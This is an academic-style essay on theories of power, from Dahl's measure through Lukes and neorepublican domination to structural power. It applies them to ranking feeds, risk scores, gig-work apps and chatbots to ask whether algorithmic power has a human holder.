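# Power Without a Human Centre: Theories of Distributed and Algorithmic Power and Population-Scale AI Systems

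## What power is, and what it would mean for it to have no human centre

In the study of politics and society, power is the ability to bring about effects that matter to people's lives. People usually assume that somebody holds it, such as a ruler, an employer, a majority or a company. Some theorists reject this assumption and locate power in markets, in offices and their rules, or in shared ideas of what is normal. Automated systems are a new case for this debate. They rank what people read, score applicants for loans and welfare, set prices and answer questions for very large numbers of people at once, often without anyone looking at the individual results. Whether anybody holds power in such cases depends partly on facts about the systems and partly on how we define "power".

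The word "power" covers two things. *Power over* is the ability to affect what another person does, believes or can choose. *Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not that involves controlling anyone else. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer and gets usable advice from a chatbot has gained power to, while the company that decides which questions the chatbot will answer has power over that person. The philosopher Hannah Arendt wanted to reserve the word for a kind of power to, the ability of people to act in concert. The sociologist Lukes (2005), in *Power*, objected that this leaves out the conflict between people, which is why anyone studies power. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, keeps both senses but treats them differently. The main worries about power to are who gets it and whether they will do harm with it, but with power over one can also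 ask whether anybody should have it at all. The argument about a missing human centre is mostly about power over.

### From winning votes to shaping wants

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Most later writers start from this definition. Under it, a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who directs traffic left at a crossing where it normally goes straight does have power over the drivers.

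Dahl put this into numbers. Let *p₁* be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and *p₂* the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that act and that response, is

*M* = *p₁* − *p₂*

Suppose a student has 1 chance in 100 of reading a certain book over the holidays, and 99 in 100 if the teacher threatens to fail him. Then *M*, Dahl's measure of the teacher's power, is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If the threat makes no difference, *M* is zero and there is no power. Dahl added that the first party's act must come before the second party's response, and that there must be some connection between the two.

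Dahl limited the relation to human beings, though A could be a person, an office, a government or some other human aggregate. Whether power requires intent is harder to settle. Max Weber, in a passage quoted on the website Who Rules America, had defined power as the chance of people to realise their own will even against resistance, but Dahl's measure, *M*, does not require a will. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming instead, *M* is below zero, which Dahl called negative power. The political scientist Baldwin objects in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that to "get" someone to do something implies purpose. That may be right about ordinary English, but Dahl wrote explicitly that the measure is independent of what A intends, and the lawn example makes little sense otherwise.

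In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied power in New Haven by counting whose proposals succeeded and who vetoed those of others in three policy areas (urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations). Different people won in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Studies of this kind treat power-holders as identifiable people with a record of getting their way.

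Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that counting who wins misses the fights that never take place. People who benefit from existing arrangements can keep a threatening matter off the agenda, sometimes before anyone has voiced it. Bachrach and Baratz called this a "nondecision", and they allowed that a group might do it unknowingly, by supporting the usual procedures. They took the phrase "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who meant by it that any form of organisation lets some conflicts into politics and shuts others out.

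So the power-holder may now be out of sight, and *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) faults Bachrach and Baratz for conflating two ways this can happen. Someone may be exercising control covertly, or the general bias of the arrangements may be shaping what happens, in which case there may be no one responsible. The distinction matters a good deal for automated systems, where a hidden power-holder is just as easy to confuse with an absent one.

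Bachrach and Baratz still recognised power only where there was a grievance, open or covert. Where the analyst found none, he had to presume consent. Lukes rejected this presumption because he thought the most effective way to avoid conflict is to shape what people want or can imagine, so that no grievance forms. He also held that a system's bias can persist through the habits of groups and the practices of institutions, without anyone choosing or intending it.

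His main case is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Indiana. East Chicago, a city with several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Neighbouring Gary, equally polluted and with a similar population, waited until 1962. One firm, US Steel, dominated Gary and hardly needed to lobby, because for years its reputation alone kept the subject from coming up. When activists did raise it, executives would agree that the smoke was terrible, then do nothing to help or hinder action. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the pollution issue tended to do badly where industry had a reputation for power.

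Anyone making a claim of this sort has to show what people would otherwise have wanted. The pluralists, as Dahl's camp came to be known, objected that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any town, and that outsiders have no business deciding which ones are important. Comparing cities is a fair reply to that objection, but a weaker one to Baldwin, who points out that Lukes repeatedly assumes, in parentheses, that clean air would not have led to job losses. If it would have, steelworkers who put up with the smoke may have been choosing wages over clean air. The evidence from Gary is strong on how a company's silence kept an issue off the agenda, but weaker on what the residents would have preferred.

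Baldwin argues that the concept of power stayed much the same from Dahl to Bachrach and Baratz to Lukes, though textbooks usually present them as holding three rival concepts. In his account, researchers looked for the same thing in less and less visible places. Bachrach and Baratz attacked one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?* and never cited Dahl's 1957 article. Lukes has since admitted that the 1957 concept is broad enough to cover all three "faces" of power. In his second edition, he also conceded that power is a capacity its holder may never use, that it can serve the interests of those subject to it, and that domination is only one form of it.

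### What can stand in A's place

An *agent* is anything that can act on something like beliefs and aims, whether or not it is conscious. A *group agent* is an organised body, such as a state or a company like US Steel, that forms and acts on its own aims. Lazar distinguishes groups, such as Meta, which have internal rules for membership or for making decisions, from mere sets of people without such rules, such as Facebook's users. A *diffuse collective* is made up of people or firms that behave alike without organising or sharing an intention.

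A *social structure* is a pattern of roles, rules, incentives and norms that shapes what happens to the people within it and persists as individuals come and go. Lukes gives the example of a large city's housing market. Renters, buyers, lenders, brokers, developers and planners each pursue their own interests, and together they produce a city in which many people on ordinary incomes cannot find a decent home they can afford. Lazar reserves the word "power" for agents, while other theorists extend it to structures.

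Lukes distinguished the exercise of power from the working of a structure in his first edition and retained the distinction in the second. To call something an exercise of power is to assume that whoever exercised it could have acted differently or, in the case of a group, that its members could have organised to do so. Lukes thinks the reason to locate power is to assign responsibility. His account still requires a power-holder, though that holder may be silent, unaware and collective.

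### Four meanings of "no human centre"

When someone says that a form of power has no human centre, they may mean any of these:

1. Nobody decides the single case.
2. Nobody intended the overall pattern.
3. Nobody can change it.
4. Nobody is answerable for it.

The four can come apart, and later sections test them separately.

Lazar uses an example from earlier writers, in which a bank enforces a car lease by software, so the car will not start if the borrower misses a payment. Nobody at the bank decided to strand a particular driver on a particular morning, but the bank wanted cars to be disabled after missed payments, can switch the system off, and has to answer for it. The housing market is nearly the reverse, because landlords and lenders decide individual cases but nobody set out to produce the shortage. Lukes still counts politicians and others in strategic positions as powerful, to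 the extent that they could remedy the shortage and do not.

For machines, whether anybody can currently change a pattern is a question of *effective control*, the ability of those who build or run a system to foresee, direct and correct what it does. People can give up this control. A firm that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot afterwards correct every copy, so it may no longer control the copies, but people can still hold it to account for choosing to publish.

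Answerability also depends on what people could have known. Lukes compares a drug company that sells a dangerous drug without knowing it is dangerous with cigarette companies before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Neither intended the damage, but only the drug company exercised power over the public, because its scientists could have discovered the danger.

Lukes ties power so closely to responsibility that "power for which nobody is answerable" is close to a contradiction in his terms. In Dahl's terms it is possible, since *M* measures only a difference in what people do. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an automated system and still disagree about whether it shows power without a centre, because they define power differently.

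### Systems that act on whole populations

A *population-scale system* is an automated system, or several built on the same model, that acts on a large share of a population. Most of the systems this report covers do one of four jobs.

A ranking system estimates how relevant each post, page or product is likely to be to a user and puts the likeliest at the top. Social media feeds and search engines work this way. A scoring system turns a record about a person into a number, such as the estimated risk that a defendant will offend again. A judge or an official consults the number, or another program acts on it directly. A pricing system similarly produces a premium or a fare. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further to give helpful answers and decline certain requests. Lazar regards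 those refusals as a way of governing users that makes an option unavailable, whereas a law would forbid the act and punish it afterwards.

Unlike older machinery, many of these systems adapt. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, describes software that monitors dealings between people and intervenes in them as they happen, and that a company can release to billions of people at once. He notes that basic research now reaches users within weeks. Besides the familiar consumer platforms, Lazar points to Aladdin, the investment platform of the asset manager BlackRock, which handles tens of trillions of dollars. Software can also influence official decisions on a large scale. The company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, had to choose one definition of fairness over others, and that choice affected thousands of cases in many jurisdictions.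 Lazar observes that nobody could previously have influenced so many bail decisions except through legislatures and courts.

Lazar compares such powers using three measures. *Degree* is how large and how robust an effect A can have on B. *Scope* is how much of B's life, and how many of B's choices, A can affect. *Concentration* is how many people A has power over. A parent has power of high degree and wide scope over very few people. A large ranking system may have power of low degree and narrow scope over very many people, and Lazar uses the example of an evenly divided electorate to show why that should still cause concern.

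Put numbers on it. Ten million people vote in a two-candidate election, and without any interference they would split 5,000,000 to 5,000,000. A system that most of them use every day makes each of them, on average, half a percentage point likelier to vote for the first candidate. In Dahl's notation *M* is 0.005, against 0.98 for the teacher's threat. Over any one voter this is next to nothing, and it touches a single choice on a single day. Across the electorate it comes to

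10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 votes

The other candidate loses each of those votes, so the result is 5,050,000 to 4,950,000, a margin of 100,000. The system would reverse any lead of less than one percentage point. It would not change the winner if a candidate were ahead by 51 to 49, so whether such a small effect matters depends on how close the election is.

There is no agreed way to combine a small degree of influence over each person and the large number of people influenced into a single measure of power. Dahl faced this problem when he compared a professor who can make ten students turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon with the New Haven police, who can stop about half of the drivers near Dahl's office from overstaying their parking time. He thought that deciding which had more power required some arbitrary choice.

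The voters would not notice either, because the system made no difference to 199 in every 200 of them and nobody could identify the exceptions. The tilt could also be unplanned, since a feed that engineers have set to maximise clicks might happen to favour one candidate's posts. Only a comparison of large groups of users, with and without the tilt, would reveal it, and the company that runs the feed is best placed to make one. If the company could have made that comparison and changed the feed, then it exercised power over the election, whether it meant to or not, by the test Lukes applied to the drug company.

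## The view that power always belongs to someone

In the election example, the power could be traced to the company that ran the feed. Many philosophers think all power can be traced to some individual or organised body that holds it. They argue that anyone who cannot find the holder should either look harder or describe the situation without calling it power. The most developed version of this view comes from the neorepublicans, political philosophers who take from ancient Rome the idea that a free person has no master.

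### Why insist on a power-holder?

The case rests partly on what people use the word "power" for. Lukes looks for power in order to assign responsibility, and the political scientist Dowding, in *Power, Luck and Freedom*, also connects power with responsibility, since how we treat luck determines how much responsibility we think agents bear. People who lose their homes in a flood can demand an explanation if a minister had the river diverted, but not if the flood had natural causes. Using "power" for both cases would blur the difference that matters most to them.

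However, people who do not hold power over a victim can still share responsibility for the victim's situation. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, point out that northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped to maintain American slavery, and that employers who refused to hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. These people shared the responsibility, but the slaves and wives were under the power of their masters and husbands. Finding the power-holder therefore does not identify everyone who is to blame. It serves the narrower but more easily defended purpose of showing whose will the victim depends on.

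Lazar has a different reason for reserving the word "power" for agents. A social structure can do things to people that we would certainly call power if one person had decided on them, and Lazar accepts that ordinary English probably allows the word in both cases. But we can describe what a housing market does to poor families without the word, by saying that it leaves them with worse prospects and fewer opportunities, whereas we have no other word for one agent's control over another. This is an argument about which vocabulary is most useful, and Lazar says that he cannot settle the older dispute. The argument works only if this description of the housing market leaves nothing out, which defenders of structural power deny.

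The most forceful argument for this view is a reduction to absurdity. For almost anything you might do, some set of other people could stop you if they all tried. Your neighbours, for instance, could block your front door tomorrow morning. If unorganised people have power over you merely because they could do this, then everybody is always in somebody's power and no reform could change that. Dowding, in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, aimed this argument at the neorepublicans, whose own theory seemed to him to have this consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the wider difficulty its current name, "cheap domination". There is little point in complaining about an evil that no society could reduce, so a theory of domination needs a way to exclude unorganised groups. The neorepublicans found one by stating more exactly what a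 dominator has to be.

### Domination as a capacity

Lovett and Pettit define freedom in terms of two parties, A and B, each an individual or a suitably organised group. A is free in making a choice to the extent that no B has an uncontrolled ability to interfere deliberately in that choice. If some B has that ability, B dominates A.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) lists four ways B can interfere with A. B can remove an option, replace it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things. But B dominates A simply by being able to interfere at will. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker speaks freely only with the employer's permission, which the employer could withdraw.

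This is why "uncontrolled" matters in the definition. A kind master still dominates his slave, because the good treatment lasts only as long as the master's mood. The control has to come from outside B, for instance from courts, laws or a public that is ready to resist. Nobody can have total protection, so Lovett and Pettit suggest the "eyeball test". People have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their ability to interfere. The complaint is serious when the choices at stake are basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, changing where one lives and making contracts.

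On this account, only an agent can dominate, because the wrong of domination is being dependent on somebody's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Lovett's formula that "to be dominated is to have a master". The weather and markets can do great harm, but they have no will, so they do not count as dominators.

Pettit now adds that the dominator must know about its power. An agent that does not realise it has the means to interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to interfere. Pettit differs here from Lukes, who held a drug company responsible for a danger its scientists could have discovered but had not. If a company has never suspected that its feed can sway elections, it may already be exercising power over voters by Lukes's test, but on Pettit's account it does not yet dominate them in that respect. The two accounts probably differ little for a large platform, since its engineers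 know that they can move political posts up or down, even if they have never measured how this affects votes.

Pettit wrote the 2026 paper in reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks that what people object to in slavery and caste is being inferior to other individual people. Kolodny therefore regards ranking a person below a collective body as a category mistake. A citizen can complain of being inferior to the officials who make the state's decisions, but not to the state. Pettit replies that a collective can have a will and can subject people to it. Extended to business, Pettit's account allows a worker to complain about the company itself, while Kolodny would have the worker look for the individuals behind it. Both views require that someone or something holds the power, and Kolodny's requires that the holder be human.

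### When a crowd can dominate

To answer the coalition problem, neorepublicans needed to say which sets of people can act together. In 2011, Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proposed that a group dominates only if it is a group agent, with shared beliefs and intentions and some organisation for acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who could drive their professor out if they all chose to. Even if they all despise him, they do not dominate him, because they have no arrangement for driving him out. The same is true of diffuse collectives, such as shoppers whose combined purchases move prices.

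*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) found a gap in this answer. Neorepublicans say that a government dominates its citizens unless the people have the power to resist it. But the people of a large democracy disagree about too much to be a group agent. If they can still resist the state, then unorganised people sometimes have power, and a public strong enough to resist a state is strong enough to crush any one of its members. It seems, then, that either the government or the public must dominate each citizen.

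Lovett and Pettit reply that there is something in between a mere multitude and a group agent, which, following Simpson, they call a team. The participants in a consumer boycott are a team. They act jointly for one limited purpose and have no lasting will beyond it. A set of people who merely might form a team has no joint abilities until it meets certain conditions, which Lovett and Pettit explain with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two residents of the neighbourhood could overpower her together, though none could do it alone. Suppose that two of them, B and C, would both like to. They still cannot attack as a pair unless:

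- each knows that the other wants to, and each knows that the other knows;
- some way of doing it, such as a time and a place to meet, is obvious to both.

In a reasonably healthy society, B and C are unlikely to discover each other, because asking a neighbour to join you in a mugging is dangerous. So they do not dominate the jogger. She would be in danger if they did discover each other, but they would then be an actual team, and the law can act against gangs.

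The situation is different when a Black customer walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century and all the other customers are white. Each of them knows that if anyone orders the newcomer to leave, the rest will help to enforce the order. They have never planned anything together, but they could act at once, so they dominate him even if they leave him alone. Lovett has more recently called such a group a latent team, meaning that it has already solved the problem of acting together or is just about to. This concept also deals with Simpson's dilemma. Citizens who can count on one another's support if the government attacks democracy are a latent team against the government, but they have no such understanding about any particular neighbour.

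Pettit makes the same point by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, you are already dominated. If it is only possible *that* such an agent will come into being, you face a risk, which is worth worrying about only in proportion to its probability. Pettit has also become more willing to say that a team has a will. His example is a crew of beach lifesavers with fixed plans for a few emergencies and no procedure for anything else. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the swimmers.

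This seems a good answer to the charge that everybody always dominates everybody, but it gives odd results in some borderline cases. Simpson describes a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him together. Lovett and Pettit say that if the masters have not yet reached an understanding, they do not dominate him as a team, though they grant that he may have every reason to fear them because an understanding would be easy to reach. On this view, domination would begin when two masters reached an understanding by exchanging a glance, even though the slave's situation would barely change at that moment.

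Another drawback is that we can no longer identify domination by reading the laws. Dowding objected that once we distinguish actual from potential coalitions, we have to consider how people are disposed to behave and what they expect of each other. Lovett and Pettit in effect accept this, since their conditions of mutual knowledge consist of such expectations. But these expectations themselves need explaining. Because diners in an expensive restaurant share a sense of who belongs there, they can rely on one another, and on the staff, to eject a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet. A theory on which only agents can dominate therefore still needs social norms to explain why one crowd is dangerous and another is not.

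### Structures that help people dominate

Neorepublicans accept that social structures can give some people power over others. Lovett and Pettit say that background structures "facilitate" domination, but can be called dominating only in a derived sense. The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan, a critic of this position, calls it the facilitation view. A nineteenth-century husband had power over his wife because of marriage law, custom and the refusal of employers to hire her. Without them, his only advantage might have been physical strength. On the facilitation view, the laws and customs are the source of his power, but it is the husband who dominates. Lazar similarly describes American law, policing and criminal justice as structures that give White Americans power over Black Americans.

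Hasan objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this makes the social background inessential. The theory treats a tyrant who forces you to obey through law and custom as the same kind of thing as a bandit who does it with a gun. Pettit largely accepts the comparison, since he thinks a mugger does dominate the victim, though only while the opportunity lasts. Whether this is a defect depends on which complaint the concept is meant to capture. The bandit and the tyrant have something important in common if the complaint is about being at somebody's mercy, but the bandit is a poor model if it is about having a lower standing in society.

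The facilitation view also leaves some serious harms without a dominator. Pettit mentions workers whose hard-earned skills lose all their value because of a new technology, although nobody set out to deprive them of anything. He thinks they can still complain of injustice to the state, which did not cause the loss but is uniquely able to put it right, though there may be nobody to blame. The loss may also expose them to domination later, if an employer exploits their plight to impose a contract that leaves them at its mercy. Pettit's position is therefore milder than the slogan about masters suggests, because he holds that power always belongs to someone but accepts that a society can be unjust to people even when nobody in particular has used power over them.

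### Luck and reasons

Dowding argues in *Rational Choice and Political Power* that it is often a mistake to infer that a group is powerful because it keeps getting what it wants. He measures power by the resources that actors can use in bargaining, and finds that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky. The luck is *systematic* when it comes from lasting features of the society, so that whoever occupies a certain position benefits without having to try.

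Gary, the polluted steel town in Crenson's study, illustrates the distinction. If the town's politicians kept quiet about the smoke because they feared what US Steel might do, the company's reputation was a resource and the company had power. If they kept quiet because their voters needed jobs, and would have done the same for any large employer, US Steel was systematically lucky. Defenders of the agent-only view can therefore explain regular, one-sided outcomes without saying that the economy holds power.

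*Power and Luck* (2012), a paper on Lukes's website, questions whether this tells us anything new about power, and objects that it takes political questions out of politics. Critics also cite the mafia boss whose men carry out wishes he has never expressed. He gets what he wants without doing anything, and it would be strange to call him lucky. Dowding can reply that the boss has plenty of resources and just does not need to use them. That seems right, but it makes the distinction hard to apply to large companies, because the size that makes officials eager to please a company would also let it punish them.

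The German philosopher Rainer Forst starts from the person who obeys. In *Noumenal Power* (2015) he defines power as A's capacity to motivate B to think or do something that B would not otherwise have thought or done. It works by affecting the reasons that B has, or believes B has. They need not be good reasons, since threats, lies and ideologies can all supply them. A kidnapper has power over a family that takes the threat seriously and pays. If the family refuses, the kidnapper can still kill the hostage, but he is then using force because his power has failed. Forst also thinks that structures last because people accept some justification for them, and that other people can exploit this acceptance.

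The bank that disables borrowers' cars by software has power, in Forst's sense, over a borrower who pays on time because she knows about the device, since she is responding to a reason. Software that makes an act impossible is closer to handcuffs than to a command, because a borrower whose car will not start has no reason to respond to, although the prospect of it still gives everyone else a reason to comply.

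### Platforms as dominators

The political theorist Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's theory to social media companies. He chose an agent-centred account because these companies' powers are centralised and under the intentional control of corporate bodies. He describes two ways they dominate citizens.

One is content moderation, in which companies decide what counts as hate speech or nudity under rules that leave them wide discretion. In 2020, for example, Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. Aytac's argument does not depend on whether moderators usually decide correctly. Citizens need the large platforms to challenge the powerful effectively, but they can use these platforms only as long as the companies allow it. He calls this *quasi-public domination*, because a private body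 interferes with people in their role as citizens.

The other is control over visibility. Citizens can approach a political opponent by exchanging reasons, attacking, or doing both. A feed that rewards outrage makes exchanging reasons slower and more unpleasant, which Aytac thinks narrows people's choices. He would object equally to a feed that forced everyone to be civil.

This part of the argument is less secure. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that Pettit has counted something as unjust interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. On this view, if you unknowingly take a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro, you have done them no injustice. Likewise, a company that maximises clicks may not intend to make calm debate harder. Aytac can give a good reply, that domination requires only the capacity to interfere. If the company could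 rearrange the feed tomorrow to make debate harder, citizens depend on its goodwill whatever it intends today. But the company has that capacity only if feeds really do change how people argue, and Aytac admits that the evidence on echo chambers is mixed. If need be, he limits the claim to the smaller group of users for whom the effect is well supported.

Aytac also considers the objection that social media have given ordinary people more ways to speak than they ever had. He compares this to a loan, which increases what the borrower can do but may also put the borrower under the lender's power. Another objection is that democratic states already regulate these companies. Aytac replies that the companies interpret vague legal terms for themselves and that regulation lags behind the technology. He has since proposed that boards of randomly selected citizens provide the missing control.

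If only agents dominate, automation might sometimes make people freer. Hamilton discusses an argument of this kind by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram. An algorithm has no will, so replacing an official who may be hungry, proud or in a bad mood with software removes that official's discretion and could reduce domination. Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise the software may just carry out the will of the people who made it, which would move the clerk's power to people the applicant will never meet.

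### The boss behind the app

Delivery and warehouse work is the hardest everyday case for this view because many of these workers receive their instructions from software. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) examine ride-hailing and food delivery, where an algorithm can assign a task, set the pay and evaluate the result without a human manager. They define algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, in part or in whole.

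They compare the apps with three powers that managers have always had. Managers control information. In a 2016 study of Uber by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, the app showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so drivers could not tell whether a trip was worth taking. Managers also assign tasks, which the apps do partly through prices that change from minute to minute. If the company lowers the pay for working now, a driver who can work now, work later or stay at home still has three options, but one is worse than before, and by Pettit's definition the company has interfered. Finally, managers judge performance. In a 2015 study, drivers whose average passenger rating fell below 4.7 out of 5 became afraid of losing their jobs.

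Muldoon and Raekstad argue that none of this is a new form of power. The owners and managers share intentions about how to run the workforce, so they form a group agent, and the software lets them interfere more often and in more detail than any supervisor could. The same kind of software can work differently under different owners. CoopCycle, a federation of delivery co-operatives, uses its own program to match couriers with orders, but the couriers are the owners. The political philosopher Christiaens (2024) also favours co-operative platforms, though he doubts that they can easily become a realistic alternative. He thinks that structural domination, as well as domination by particular bosses, undermines gig workers' autonomy.

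The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes such workplaces differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account, in which "algo-bosses" have replaced human ones in some warehouses and delivery firms. They assign workloads, and they cut the paid hours of people who fall short of the algorithms' own standards of efficiency, or dismiss them. The workers usually have no way to contest this. The encyclopedia presents it as a possible modern counterpart to having a master, but without an agent who is the master.

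Shaf Hussain, a London courier, gave a description that fits both readings. In Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), he said that companies were controlling him and his colleagues, and also that he liked having no "human boss" over him. He is only one courier, but he distinguishes clearly between having no supervisor and being free of companies' control.

Muldoon and Raekstad anticipated the reading that algorithmic management has no boss. Even if the software came to need little or no human intervention, they argue, what matters morally is that the bosses chose to introduce the system and continue to sustain it. This is convincing for ordinary gig work, because the company chose the rule by which the software dismisses couriers, profits from it and could change it. A manager may truthfully say "the system did it", but the system is how the company exercises its power. Muldoon and Raekstad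 also give little weight to companies' promises to treat workers better, because a company that can break its promise at will has given up none of its power.

Their reply depends on someone still sustaining the system. Muldoon and Raekstad mention a thought experiment by the philosopher Gwilym David Blunt, in which a legislator sets up an oppressive regime run by automata and dies soon afterwards. The automata go on enforcing the rules with no living person in control. Muldoon and Raekstad call this algorithmic domination, because people are subject to an uncontrolled power, but elsewhere in the article they define domination as a relation in which some B can interfere with A. They say they wish to remain agnostic about whether only agents can dominate. Pettit and Lovett cannot be agnostic. They would have to show either that the automata are agents or that someone alive could stop them and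 is failing to. Otherwise, they would have to conclude that the legislator's subjects stopped being dominated on the day he died, although nothing in their lives had changed.

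## The view that social structures can hold power

Blunt's dead legislator is imaginary, but people do sometimes face a force that nobody they can find seems to direct. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008) takes its title from a scene in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver replies that the bank gave him his orders, that he will lose his job if he refuses, and that if the farmer kills him, another man will be on the tractor long before the farmer is hanged. The farmer proposes to go after the bank's president and directors, but the driver has heard that the bank gets orders from the East to make the land profitable or close. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver says, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot."

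Lukes thinks the farmer is subject to power only if somebody along this chain could have acted differently. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks the farmer may be subject to power even if no such person can be found.

### Power as a set of boundaries

In *De-facing power* (1998), Hayward proposed defining power as a network of social boundaries that limit what is possible for everybody, "powerful" and "powerless" alike. Political scientists usually treat it instead as an instrument that powerful people use on others. Hayward (2000) counts norms, identities and institutions among these boundaries. They do not determine what anyone does, since students can still be lazy and women can still be combative, but rewards and penalties make some behaviour easier than others, so most people follow a predictable pattern.

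In the dialogue, Hayward tests this on Lukes's example of the housing market in an older American city. Factories and middle-class white families left such cities during the twentieth century. A family that moved to a suburb wanted good public services and low taxes, and few people would blame it for that. But together these moves shrank the cities' tax base just as Black migrants from the rural South were arriving and needed homes. Some suburbs then used zoning to keep out apartment buildings. Lukes counts the officials who did this as powerful. Hayward points out that they answer to local voters, who do not include the people the zoning keeps out, and that they have to compete with neighbouring towns for businesses and rich residents. An official who refused to zone this way might soon lose office, much as the tractor driver would lose the job.

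The pattern was also once the work of identifiable power-holders. The Federal Housing Administration, set up in the 1930s, guaranteed home loans for white buyers on condition that they bought in racially exclusive neighbourhoods. Until the early 1960s it insured close to a third of new American housing mortgages, and less than two per cent of those it insured went to African Americans. Hayward writes that by 2008 no government agency discriminated in mortgage lending, but the programme had left white homeowners with a stake in property values and in local control of taxes and zoning. The case is about as close as real life comes to Blunt's legislator, because these homeowners kept housing unequal by pursuing their interests in ordinary ways.

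The political theorist Iris Marion Young is the best-known writer on *structural injustice*, injustice that arises from many people's actions even if none of them is to blame. Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* describes hundreds of people who hurry out of a building when a fire alarm rings and injure a wheelchair user who cannot get out of their way. Even if nobody was careless, a just society should try to prevent such injuries and compensate the victim, because the harm came from avoidable human actions rather than a natural disaster. Young thought that people who contribute to such outcomes share a political responsibility to change them, even if they are not at fault.

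Showing that structural injustice is a form of power takes a further argument, since Pettit accepts that workers whose skills lose their value can suffer an injustice that nobody inflicted. Hayward starts from the view that the purpose of studying power is to criticise limits on freedom that are significant, unequal and open to change. Some of these limits have no culprit, so a definition of power that covers only those with one leaves out part of the subject. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) also proposes that power relations are more legitimate the more they allow the people they affect to help reshape them. This standard can be applied without finding a culprit.

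Lukes replies that we can study and oppose a structure without calling it a source of power, and that calling it one gives the powerful an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, pointed to a structural limit, explaining that the Constitution made state and local officials the first to respond. But Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, treated following procedure as a choice. He ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests and sent help. Hayward accepts that Lukes has identified a danger but sees a matching one in looking only for wrongdoers, since people may then conclude that a pattern without any is acceptable. In her example from American discrimination law, the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren could order a remedy where there was a pattern of discriminatory effects, but under his two successors it required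 proof that a public body had intended to discriminate.

Lukes and Dowding are closer than their vocabularies suggest. Lukes grants that white flight needs a structural explanation, and that politicians can be responsible for remedying effects they did nothing to cause. Dowding, in *Agency and structure* (2008), argues that structural and agent-centred accounts can describe the same world without contradiction, and that the choice between them reflects what the describer wants to change. That seems right about the housing market. Bates, in *Re-structuring Power* (2010), objects that neither writer fully shows how power can lie in structures and agents at once.

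Other philosophers make the stronger claim that a person can suffer *domination* without a dominating agent. The claim has at least three versions. Some say that markets dominate everyone who trades in them, including the owners of firms. Others say that norms of unequal status dominate people who are in no particular person's power. Jaarte argues that people who never coordinate can dominate someone together. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

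### Markets that govern the owners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the claim about markets to Karl Marx, as the political theorist William Clare Roberts reads him. In this reading, producers in a market are like enslaved people in that they cannot act on their own judgment. For enslaved people, everything depends on their master's will, while producers must make whatever is most profitable or lose out to competitors who do. Producers can contest the market only by selling something better or cheaper, which keeps the market going. Marx himself wrote of "external coercive laws" that have power over every individual capitalist.

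If this is true, it seems to follow that employers do not dominate their workers. The political theorist Michael Thompson describes a factory owner who might move production abroad for cheaper labour. Thompson argues that the logic of the economy makes the move likely whatever the owner's character, so the workers depend more on the system than on the owner.

*Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper on domination at work, gives two replies. First, even an owner with no economic freedom could still harass workers or pressure them over politics, so they would still be at the owner's mercy. Second, most owners do have economic freedom. Following the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, the paper treats a choice as involuntary only if every alternative would push the chooser below some minimum level of well-being. This is true of a highwayman's victim and of a worker who would otherwise starve, but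 not of an owner who would merely earn less. The paper concedes that anyone who wants to predict how employers will behave should study the market rather than the employers' characters.

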